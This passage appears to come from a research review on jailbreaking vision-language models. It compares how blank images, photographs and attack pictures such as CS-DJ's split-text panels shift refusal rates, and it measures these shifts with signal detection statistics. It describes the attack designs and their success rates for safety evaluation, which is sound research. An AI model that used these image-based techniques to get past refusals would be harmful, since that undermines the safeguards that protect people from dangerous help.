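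Wang and colleagues also describe the pictures' effects as smaller but consistently positive across models. But these effects are ranges, which can't be negative, so positive values on every model do not mean that pictures raised the ASR on every model.

Floors and ceilings also limit the main effects. On Gemma 3 12B, the ASR for stories was already 97.9%, so no picture could add much. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of the six framings had an ASR below 6%, and most successes came from the structured framing, which had an ASR of 32.1%. An average over all six framings could hide a strong picture effect in the few combinations where the ASR had room to change. A table of every picture with every framing would show such an effect, but the published tables report pictures and framings separately.

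### ViSafe-Eval

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ViSafe-Eval to help find the internal units behind refusals. ViSafe-Eval crosses 472 harmful goals with three kinds of question and eight image conditions, which makes about 11,300 cases for each of ten models.

The three questions are the bare request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question asking for the steps of whatever activity the image shows. The eight conditions are no image, a white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and three images of the harmful request, displayed in plain type, in handwriting, and on a poster. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. For harmful requests, it also counted evasive answers and warnings without harmful detail as refusals.

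These are refusal rates for the bare request on six of the models, with the average of all ten:

| Model | No image | Blank | Harmful picture | Noise | Ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.4% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
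| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Average of ten | 92.6% | 92.5% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 95.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that, within this set of goals, refusal depends mainly on the text, not the image. Their strongest evidence comes from comparing the bare request with the harmless question. With a harmful picture, the ten models refused the bare request 90.9% of the time on average but the harmless question only 18.0% of the time, a difference of 73 points. Adding a harmful picture where there had been no image lowered refusals of the bare request by less than 2 points and raised refusals of the harmless question by about 15.

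Most of those 15 points don't come from harm in the picture. Pairing a harmless question with an unrelated, ordinary photograph raised the average refusal rate from 2.6% to 13.9%, and the harmful picture raised it only 4 points more. Perhaps the models, or the judge, treated the mismatch between question and photograph as a reason not to answer.

### What the averages hide

Averaged across ten models, refusal rates were almost identical with no image (92.6%), a blank image (92.5%) and a harmful picture (90.9%), but these averages combine opposite effects that partly cancel. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding a blank image lowered refusals by 5.5 points, and replacing it with a harmful picture lowered them by another 8.3. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image raised refusals by 10.0 points, and the harmful picture made no further difference. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the two effects were +1.5 and −0.4 points. Across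 all ten models, the total effect of a harmful picture compared with no image ranged from −13.8 to +10.0 points.

Li and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B as exceptions. They report that in about half of the cases where the harmful picture made Qwen2.5-VL-7B comply instead of refusing, the model referred to the image first. Refusals also fell, by 11.4 points, for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which they don't list as an exception.

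High refusal rates make such changes look smaller than they are. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, so compliance more than doubled, from 9.3% (44 requests) to 23.1% (109 requests). By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least about 60% of the compliant answers needed the image, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the image barely matters on this model.

The effect is more consistent when the control is an ordinary photograph. Nine of the ten models refused the bare request less often with the harmful picture than with the photograph, and the tenth, Gemma 4 31B, refused equally often with both. The average difference is 4 points. If the two kinds of image were equally likely to get fewer refusals, all nine differences would go in the same direction about 0.4% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the models aren't independent, with six of them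 coming from the Qwen family. The photographs were also chosen at random and had no connection to the requests, so the difference may reflect the harmful pictures' relevance as much as their harm.

### Goals that the models already refused

The near-total refusal in ViSafe-Eval results partly from how Li and colleagues chose the goals. They collected 1,873, kept 992 after a quality check, and then kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This rule guarantees an average text-only refusal rate of at least 80%, assuming the models gave the same answers in the later test. JailBreakV-28K did the opposite, keeping the prompts that had succeeded as text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to goals that models firmly refuse.

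The selection left out the requests on which the models were undecided, where an image might have made the most difference. It also left little room for an image to increase refusals, since the average refusal rate was already 92.6%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image could add at most 3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' paired test, the same model refused far more harmless requests with a blank image than without one, which challenges the broader idea that refusal depends mainly on the text.

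Even within this set, the image matters more when the question is neutral. The question's wording never changes and contains nothing harmful, so any sign of harm must come from the image. With a harmful scene, the ten models refused 65% of the time on average, from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The variant of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused only 50.8% of the time. When the image displayed the harmful request as plain text, the average refusal rate rose to 88%, and Li and colleagues infer that refusals follow the words a model can read in an image. But the text states the goal exactly, while a scene only suggests it, so the higher rate may come from a more explicit request rather than a special sensitivity to text.

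This design also does not compare the text and the image quite evenly. Changing the question from harmful to harmless changes what the user wants, so any well-trained model should respond differently, whereas changing the picture beside a bare request leaves the harmful goal in place. MMJailBench avoids this problem by keeping the goal fixed while it varies the framing, but its framings are all jailbreaks. Its finding that the text matters most therefore means that some jailbreak wordings work much better than others, while the same finding in the other study means that models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither study crosses a bare request and a jailbreak version of it with the same set of images.

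### Vision tests in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the model, includes a vision test that uses disallowed requests combining text and images. It reports the share of responses that count as safe. The card doesn't describe running the same requests with the images removed or blanked, so it has no blind baseline for these scores.

The card reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the image tests, apart from a statistically insignificant decline on hate. This comparison keeps the requests fixed and changes the model, so it can show that the newer model handles such inputs more safely, but not that it has become better at recognising danger in images. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks overall, so better refusal of the text could account for some or all of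 the gain.

The scores in the jailbreak section can't serve as the missing baseline because that section uses different prompts, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Any difference between the two sections' scores could come from the prompts as well as the image. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also list vision and jailbreaks under separate headings.

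Rerunning the vision requests with a blank image would require no new prompts, but a safety score alone would count a question about the missing picture as a safe reply.

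## What a blank image does to refusal

Since 2024, researchers have found that attaching a blank white image to a harmful request can make some models refuse much less often and others much more often. A blank image is therefore not a safe substitute for having no image, even though it contains nothing that could persuade a model to help.

### Early reports in both directions

Before building the HADES attack, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, tested how VLMs respond to 750 harmful instructions in plain words. They sent each instruction with no image, with a blank image and with a real picture of the harmful thing it mentioned. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) for five of the models, with the presence and content effects in points:

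| Model | No image | Blank | Harmful picture | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% | +28.0 | +14.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% | +25.3 | +9.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% | +6.0 | +14.7 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% | +23.3 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% | −0.9 | +3.3 |

On LLaVA-1.5, ASR was 42 points higher with the harmful picture than with no image, but a blank image produced two thirds of that increase. On MiniGPT-4, most of the increase came from the picture's content. The result for Gemini Pro Vision is harder to trust because its ASR without an image was exactly zero in all five categories of harm, although the text-only Gemini Pro reached 7.5%. A filter outside the model, or a fault in how the service handled prompts without images, could have produced those zeros and inflated the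 presence effect.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found an even larger presence effect. They used 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model did not need to answer the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 1.9% of the questions alone, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original picture. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the blank image raised the rate from 0.7% to 38.5%, more than the original picture, which raised it to 31.8%.

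The blank image's effect also depended on the prompt's wording. When Liu and colleagues replaced the plain questions with jailbreak prompts, the blank image raised the 7B model's unsafe rate only from 12.7% to 23.9%, a presence effect of 11 points, compared with 55 for the plain questions. A presence effect measured with plain questions may therefore not apply to jailbreak prompts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an image moves the model's internal state away from the plain text used in its safety training. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues more specifically, from internal measurements on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, that images make requests look safer to a model. It attributes this to the visual input itself, because blank images have the same effect. If that were true of VLMs in general, a blank image should never make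 a model stricter.

Adding a white image made two models refuse more harmless instructions in Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. Both models had been trained further on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of the instructions without an image and 42.2% with a white one. For InternVL2.5-8B, the rates were 38.0% and 48.7%. Most of the harmful examples in VLGuard pair an image with a short refusal, often one that begins with an apology. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models learned to respond cautiously to images in general rather than to recognise dangerous ones.

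Each of these three behavioural tests paired the blank image with only one kind of request, harmful or harmless. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may have become worse at recognising harm, or less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing both harmful and harmless requests.

### Measuring the refusal threshold

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a decision-maker distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily it says yes. For refusals, imagine that a model gives every request a score for apparent harm and refuses when the score is above a certain bar. The scores of harmful requests form one bell curve, and those of harmless requests form another of the same width, centred lower. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then

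d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of the two curves. A higher d′ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The second, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a lower c means more refusals.

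With zero at the midpoint between the two curves, the harmful curve is centred at d′/2 and the harmless curve at −d′/2. A bar at c then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(F), and adding them gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

Zhang and colleagues measure the refusal threshold with c. They define the threshold shift as how much c falls when they add an image, so a positive shift means the model has become stricter. Because z is infinite at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, they add half a refusal to each count and one to each total before calculating the rates.

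Their largest fall in refusals of harmful requests shows how the measures work. It occurred on a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, the study that introduced VLGuard. A safety classifier had flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, and Zong and colleagues retrained the model without the harmful samples they had identified. This "Clean" version gave the following results:

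| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 61.8% | 20.9% | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The shift is −(1.10 − 0.25) = −0.85, while d′ hardly changes. By these measures, the blank image made the model less willing to refuse either kind of request but left it about as able to tell them apart. If refusals of harmful requests had instead fallen to 29.3% while refusals of harmless ones stayed at 20.9%, d′ would have dropped from 1.11 to 0.27, a sign that the model could barely tell them apart. A test with only harmful requests would show the same 32.5-point fall in both cases.

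This reading assumes two bell curves of equal width. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 41 to 24.5 percentage points, which could look like a loss of discrimination. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a check that does not assume bell curves. Within each set, they compared the number of requests that changed from an answer to a refusal with the number that changed the other way. On the Clean model, refusals became clearly less common in both sets.

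### Seventeen clear shifts in 22 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open-weight VLMs from nine families. Five of the models can answer with or without reasoning first, so testing both modes gave 22 settings in total. The requests came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmless requests. A language model wrote harmful prompts, then rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. Zhang and colleagues used 655 of the benchmark's harmful requests and the 1,319 harmless requests in its hard subset, which several of the largest models had refused.

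No request mentions an image. Each model received every request in five forms: alone, with a white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty everyday photographs, and with a long passage of neutral text. Another open model, Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each response was a refusal.

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, in the sense that the 95% interval excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven became looser. The table gives half of the settings:

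| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful refused: no image | Harmful refused: blank | Harmless refused: no image | Harmless refused: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% | 89.2% | 5.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% | 96.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
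| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2% | 95.4% | 56.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (not clear) | +0.09 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 87.4% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.26 | −0.32 | 95.4% | 89.6% | 31.5% | 27.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 50.8% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |
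| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 3.0% |

These results are unlikely to be due to chance or one judge's bias. Sixteen of the 17 shifts remained clear after correction for 22 comparisons. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the first on 95.3% of responses and found a clear shift in 18 settings. Every shift that was clear under both judges had the same direction.

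*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same measures to 13 language models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. On average, c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, a difference of 0.25. The blank image shifted c by an average of 0.42, ignoring direction. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differed, but a blank image can evidently shift c as much as an explicit instruction about when to refuse.

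In 14 settings, the blank image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction, as expected if the image shifts the threshold for refusing. Pixtral-12B did not fit this pattern. Its refusals of harmful requests halved while its refusals of harmless ones rose slightly, and d′ fell by 0.75. Zhang and colleagues count this setting as looser, but the main change is that the model became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Across all 22 settings, d′ fell clearly in eight and rose clearly in three.

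Some changes in d′ depend on very few responses. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered about 20 of the 655 harmful requests without an image and about 10 with a blank one. Because z is steep near 100%, this difference of about ten responses is enough to produce the entire change in z(H).

### Why the direction differs

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Refusal rates without an image do not reliably predict the shift. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused almost the same shares of both sets when there was no image, yet their shifts were +0.52 and −0.54. Reasoning can't be the general explanation either, because Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and the version of Kimi-VL without reasoning both became stricter.

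Comparing the two versions of LLaVA gives better evidence. For the "Mixed" version, Zong and colleagues added VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, to the training data, and the blank image made the model stricter by 0.48. The "Clean" version had no such examples, and the blank image made it looser by 0.85. The two have the same architecture and largely the same training data, so the safety examples are a likely reason for the difference. This agrees with the results of Ding and colleagues on two other models, and it suggests that the weaker refusals in the 2024 studies come from how developers trained those models rather than from a fixed property of visual input.

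A blank image can help attackers or hinder ordinary users, depending on the model. With reasoning on, MiMo-VL-7B let through 9.3% of the harmful requests without an image and 29.0% with a blank one. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 68% of the requests it let through with the blank image would not have got through without it. The attacker needs no special wording. On Qwen3-VL-2B, attaching an irrelevant picture to a legitimate question may instead cause a refusal.

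These are refusal rates, not attack success rates. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained real help, so the fall in refusals is only an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

### Photographs and filler text

Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image correlated at +0.97 with the shift from the single photograph and at +0.93 with the shift from the twenty photographs. Zhang and colleagues also varied the size and number of blank images in some settings. In the 15 of those settings with a clear shift, none of the variations reversed its direction. A smaller image usually produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift.

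A blank image and a photograph can affect an individual model differently, even when the correlation across models is high. Without reasoning, MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of harmful requests without an image, 87.5% with the single photograph and 69.6% with the blank image, although the two images had similar effects on harmless requests. On Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, the blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 72.5% to 86.1%, while the twenty photographs lowered them to 69.2%.

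To test the effect of prompt length, Zhang and colleagues placed neutral filler text before the request, using as many tokens as the image. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler did not reproduce the image's shift. It had a much smaller effect in nine and moved the threshold in the opposite direction in two. On GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on, for example, the shift was −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the filler.

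In the other four settings, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more:

| Setting | Shift with blank image | Shift with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | −0.86 | −0.73 |

Length could therefore explain the shift in these settings. But the image came after the request on all three models, while this filler came before it. When Zhang and colleagues moved the filler to the image's position, the image had a clearly larger effect than the filler on Gemma 3 12B and on InternVL3.5-8B without reasoning. That left only two of the four settings where the image's effect could not be separated from the effect of length, so the filler's position matters as well as its number of tokens.

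Two more of the 17 clear shifts, those of Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B, are uncertain because neither model was tested with filler of matching length, and the general-purpose passage moved their thresholds further than the blank image did. The evidence that the presence of an image causes the shift is strongest for the 11 settings where filler did not reproduce it.

### The dispute over text and image

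Zhang and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who had concluded from ViSafe-Eval that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". The two studies have six settings in common. This table gives the refusal rates without an image and with a blank one:

| Setting | Harmful, ViSafe-Eval | Harmful, OR-Bench | Harmless, ViSafe-Eval | Harmless, OR-Bench |
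|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6% | 90.1 → 96.8% | 6.1 → 15.3% | 40.0 → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 97.0 → 98.5% | 96.9 → 98.5% | 2.0 → 5.3% | 50.3 → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0% | 97.1 → 97.9% | 1.1 → 0.9% | 40.6 → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3% | 99.2 → 99.1% | 2.4 → 3.1% | 87.4 → 83.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 98.5 → 98.3% | 95.8 → 95.3% | 2.7 → 3.1% | 57.6 → 52.2% |
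| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2% | 95.4 → 89.6% | 3.0 → 3.3% | 31.5 → 27.8% |

The studies largely agree on harmful requests. Their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct are almost identical, and refusals moved in the same direction in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B, whose refusal rate changed by less than one point in each study. The agreement is more convincing because the studies used different requests and judges, and Li and colleagues used a smaller blank image.

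The large differences are in the harmless requests. Li and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of ordinary questions filtered for more than 95% compliance, and nearly all the models refused their harmful goals. Both sets were therefore far from the threshold, so a shift would change few decisions. A shift of 0.5 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but raises 2% only to 6% and 97% only to 99%. The hard subset of OR-Bench consists of borderline requests, where the same shift is easy to see.

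Li and colleagues' data show the effect when we apply the formula for c to their harmful and harmless requests together. The blank image shifts the threshold by about +0.58 on Qwen3-VL-2B, +0.36 on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and +0.47 on Gemma 4 31B. Zhang and colleagues found shifts of +0.73 and +0.52 on the two Qwen models and did not test Gemma 4 31B. On InternVL3.5-8B, however, the ViSafe-Eval rates give almost no shift, while Zhang and colleagues found a shift of −0.26.

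Differences in the models tested add to the disagreement. ViSafe-Eval did not test Clean LLaVA, MiMo-VL or Pixtral-12B, where a blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests by 20 to 33 points. The closest model it tested was GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose refusal rate fell by about 7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate of the newer GLM-4.6V-Flash, with reasoning on, fell from 77.1% to 60.7%.

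The remaining disagreement is about the word "primarily". Across Zhang and colleagues' 22 settings, models given no image refused an average of 85.6% of the harmful requests and 36.1% of the harmless ones, a gap of 49.5 points. Adding a blank image changed the refusal rate, up or down, by an average of 9 points on the harmful set and 12 on the harmless set. In every setting, both changes were smaller than the gap between the two sets. If "primarily" means that the text has the larger effect, these data support the claim that Zhang and colleagues call incorrect.

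They are right, however, that the image's effect is too large to ignore, and averages can easily hide it. Increases and decreases cancel out, so the average change over the 22 settings is less than 3 points on each set. Li and colleagues limit their main claim to goals that models firmly refuse, but they conclude more broadly that safety decisions rely mostly on text. Someone who read only that conclusion might not test a model with an image attached, and would then miss a 32.5-point fall in refusals on Clean LLaVA.

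The 34-point rise that Zhang and colleagues found on Qwen3-VL-2B applies to harmless requests that other models had already refused. On the ordinary questions in ViSafe-Eval, the average refusal rate across ten models rose only from 2.6% to 4.6%, so most people who attach an irrelevant picture to an everyday question would not notice a difference.

### No image and blank image as controls

The choice between these two controls can reverse the apparent effect of a picture. In Ding and colleagues' test, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 32.6% of harmless instructions when each came with a related picture. That rate was 15 points higher than with no image but almost 10 points lower than with the white image. Both comparisons are correct, but the first includes the model's general tendency to refuse more when given any image, which the second leaves out.

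Using only a no-image control exaggerates the effect of an image's content on models that refuse less when given any image, as with the harmful pictures on LLaVA-1.5, and can hide that effect on models that refuse more. For example, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking refuses 71.0% of harmful requests without an image, and its refusal rate is 18 points higher with a blank image. An attack picture that left refusals at 71.0% would seem to do nothing if compared only with the no-image rate. An attacker would gain nothing over sending no image, but a developer would still want to know that the picture's content weakens refusals.

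A blank image used as the only baseline can't show whether an attacker gains anything by attaching a picture, and the blank may itself be unusual. MiMo-VL-7B without reasoning refuses 69.6% of harmful requests with a blank image and 87.5% with an ordinary photograph. An attack picture that left refusals at 80% would therefore seem to make the model safer compared with the blank, but less safe compared with the photograph.

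Running all three controls avoids most of these errors. Chen and colleagues found low ASRs both without an image and with a benign one, and much higher ASRs with their attack images, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the increase. Researchers should also report the presence effect for each model, because an average like the 2.19 points from Wang and colleagues could hide a rise on one model and a fall on another.

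Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a blank image on both harmful and harmless requests. If an attack image lowers refusals of both sets about as much as the blank image does, it has probably just shifted the model's overall threshold for refusing. If it lowers refusals of harmful requests much more than the blank image does and doesn't change refusals of harmless ones, its content has probably affected how the model treats harmful requests in particular.

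## Paired tests that change one property of the image

A blank image removes everything an attack picture shows, so comparing the two can't reveal which feature mattered. It could be the subject, the displayed words, the number of panels or just the amount of visual detail. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen et al.) tries to separate these possibilities by keeping the harmful instruction the same and changing the picture around it.

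### Four attack families and one rule

The tests used 313 requests from StrongREJECT and five main models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The pictures came from four published attack families. FigStep displays the request as text, and MML displays it in a disguised form. VisCo builds a conversation around a scene generated to match the request. CS-DJ, which Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, divides the picture into twelve panels. Three panels display parts of the request as text, and the other nine hold distractor pictures.

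Before testing the models, Chen and colleagues recorded the number of panels in each picture, how much of the canvas the request filled, and whether the panels held photographs, generated scenes or noise. They measured visual density by pixel entropy, which is higher when pixel values are more varied, and by file size after JPEG compression. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each picture with its request.

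In these paired tests, a difference in ASR is attributed to one property only if no other measured property changed. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, replacing plain coloured panels with photographs raised the ASR by 7 points. But the photographs also had higher entropy and larger files, so the increase could not be attributed to either the density or the photographs. Five of the 13 main tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and only one of these five supported attributing the difference to a single property. Another of the five repeated that test with a stricter control.

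The rule covers only the properties that Chen and colleagues measured, so other properties could change unnoticed. They also chose the rule after collecting the data, so the results could have influenced their choice. A further clause disregards any property that moves in the opposite direction to the ASR. For example, it dismisses file size as an explanation if files get smaller as the ASR rises. This is unsafe because smaller files might be causing the rise. The one difference that they attribute to a single property does not depend on this clause.

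### The image-contribution control

To check that pictures contributed at all, Chen and colleagues ran the bare request with no image and with an unrelated, harmless photograph. The table sets these results beside the ASRs of the full attacks, using one of the two versions of MML:

| Model | Bare request | Bare request with photograph | FigStep | MML | CS-DJ | VisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
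| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 81% | 28.4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 2% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13% | 90% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 96% | 60% | 57% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 78% | 84% | 67% |

On GPT-4o, 4 of the 313 bare requests succeeded, none succeeded with the photograph, and 89 succeeded with CS-DJ. The photograph lowered the ASR slightly on every model except GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where the ASR rose from 8.6% (27 requests) to 10.9% (34 requests). This increase comes from a single run and could easily be chance. If 31 verdicts changed between the two conditions, about the share that changes between identical runs on Gemma 3 4B, then 19 changes to success and 12 to failure would produce it. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 28%.

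The test with the photograph measures the effect of an image's presence only for bare requests. That effect may differ for requests with jailbreak wording, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A larger problem is that the bare request lacks the text that accompanies the image in the attack. The appendices describe no other controls for the image's contribution, and none of the listed conditions uses the attack text alone or with a blank image. The study therefore can't show how much of the 27-point increase on GPT-4o depends on the image.

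Running CS-DJ's text alone would not show whether the visual form matters, because the request appears only in the picture. A better control would present the three parts of the request as typed text, along with a blank image of the same size. Text-DJ, a close relative of CS-DJ from *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, worked much better with pictures than with typed questions. The visual form therefore probably matters for CS-DJ too, at least on Qwen3-VL models, but how well the typed version would work on GPT-4o remains unknown.

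The original tests of CS-DJ show that wording also matters. On GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues kept the same picture design and measured an ASR of 32.0% with the shortest instructions and 43.7% with the full ones.

They also built up the picture in stages, with the full instructions. The ASR was 3.2% when the picture showed the whole request, 18.8% when it showed the request in three parts, and 43.7% after they added nine contrasting photographs. The 25-point increase from the photographs is an effect of the picture's content. The 16-point increase from dividing the request is harder to classify, because an attacker could also divide a typed request.

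### Matching and swapped scenes

Only one difference satisfied the rule. It came from a test in which Chen and colleagues replaced each request's nine distractor panels with scenes generated for another request, keeping the CS-DJ layout and the three panels of text. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap lowered the ASR by 11.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.0. The published figures imply a fall from 23.2% to 11.3%, averaged over three runs per request.

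Both conditions had an average entropy of 6.62 bits per pixel, and the average file sizes were 114.6 and 114.7 KB. The average CLIP score fell from 0.254 to 0.196, which confirms that the swapped scenes matched the requests less well. Since the wording and layout also stayed the same, the result is good evidence that the relation between picture and request affects this model. Tian and Pearl's lower bound implies that at least about half of the successes with matching scenes would have failed without the match.

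In 84% of cases, the swapped scene came from a different category of harm. For example, a request about fraud might have appeared with a violent scene, and the violence could have prompted a refusal. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, swapping scenes only within each category. The ASR still fell, by 8.9 points, so the change of category can't explain most of the effect.

However, the swapped scenes still belonged to another harmful request, so the matching scenes might have made the model more likely to help, or the mismatched ones might have made it less likely to. Results with unrelated photographs in the nine panels could help to decide, but they conflict. In the three-run data, the photographs had an ASR of about 14%, so the matching scenes were 9 points higher and the swapped scenes 3 points lower. In an earlier single run, the rates were 29% with matching scenes, 24% with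 photographs and 17% with swapped scenes, so the larger gap was between the photographs and the swapped scenes. The photographs also differed from the generated scenes in density. Chen and colleagues propose settling the question with harmless generated scenes but have not run that test.

They also tested whether a closer match has a larger effect. On 120 requests, two ways of generating matching scenes produced similar CLIP scores. One set's ASR was 6 points higher than that of the swapped scenes and the other's was 4 points lower, with overlapping intervals. The test was too small, and the two sets too alike, to answer the question.

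The effect did not clearly appear on other models. Swapping the scenes lowered the ASR by about 2 points on GPT-4o, 3 on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 6 on Gemma 3 4B. None of these changes was significant, but the tests could have missed effects of this size. On InternVL3.5-8B, an additional model, the rates were 56.6% and 55.0%. The Qwen3-VL-8B result fits MMJailBench's finding that meaningful pictures raise the ASR more than blank ones, but it concerns a narrower change because both sets of scenes were meaningful.

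### Distinct pictures, noise and padding

Yang and colleagues argued that CS-DJ works because a complex picture overloads the model and weakens its defences, and that the complexity matters more than the subject. On GPT-4o, the ASR was 24.7% when all nine distractor panels held the same picture and 43.7% when they held nine contrasting ones. But they had chosen the repeated picture for its similarity and the nine others for their contrast, so the number of distinct pictures wasn't the only difference. Nine different pictures also chosen for similarity reached 32.5%, a closer comparison that reduces the gap from 19 points to 8.

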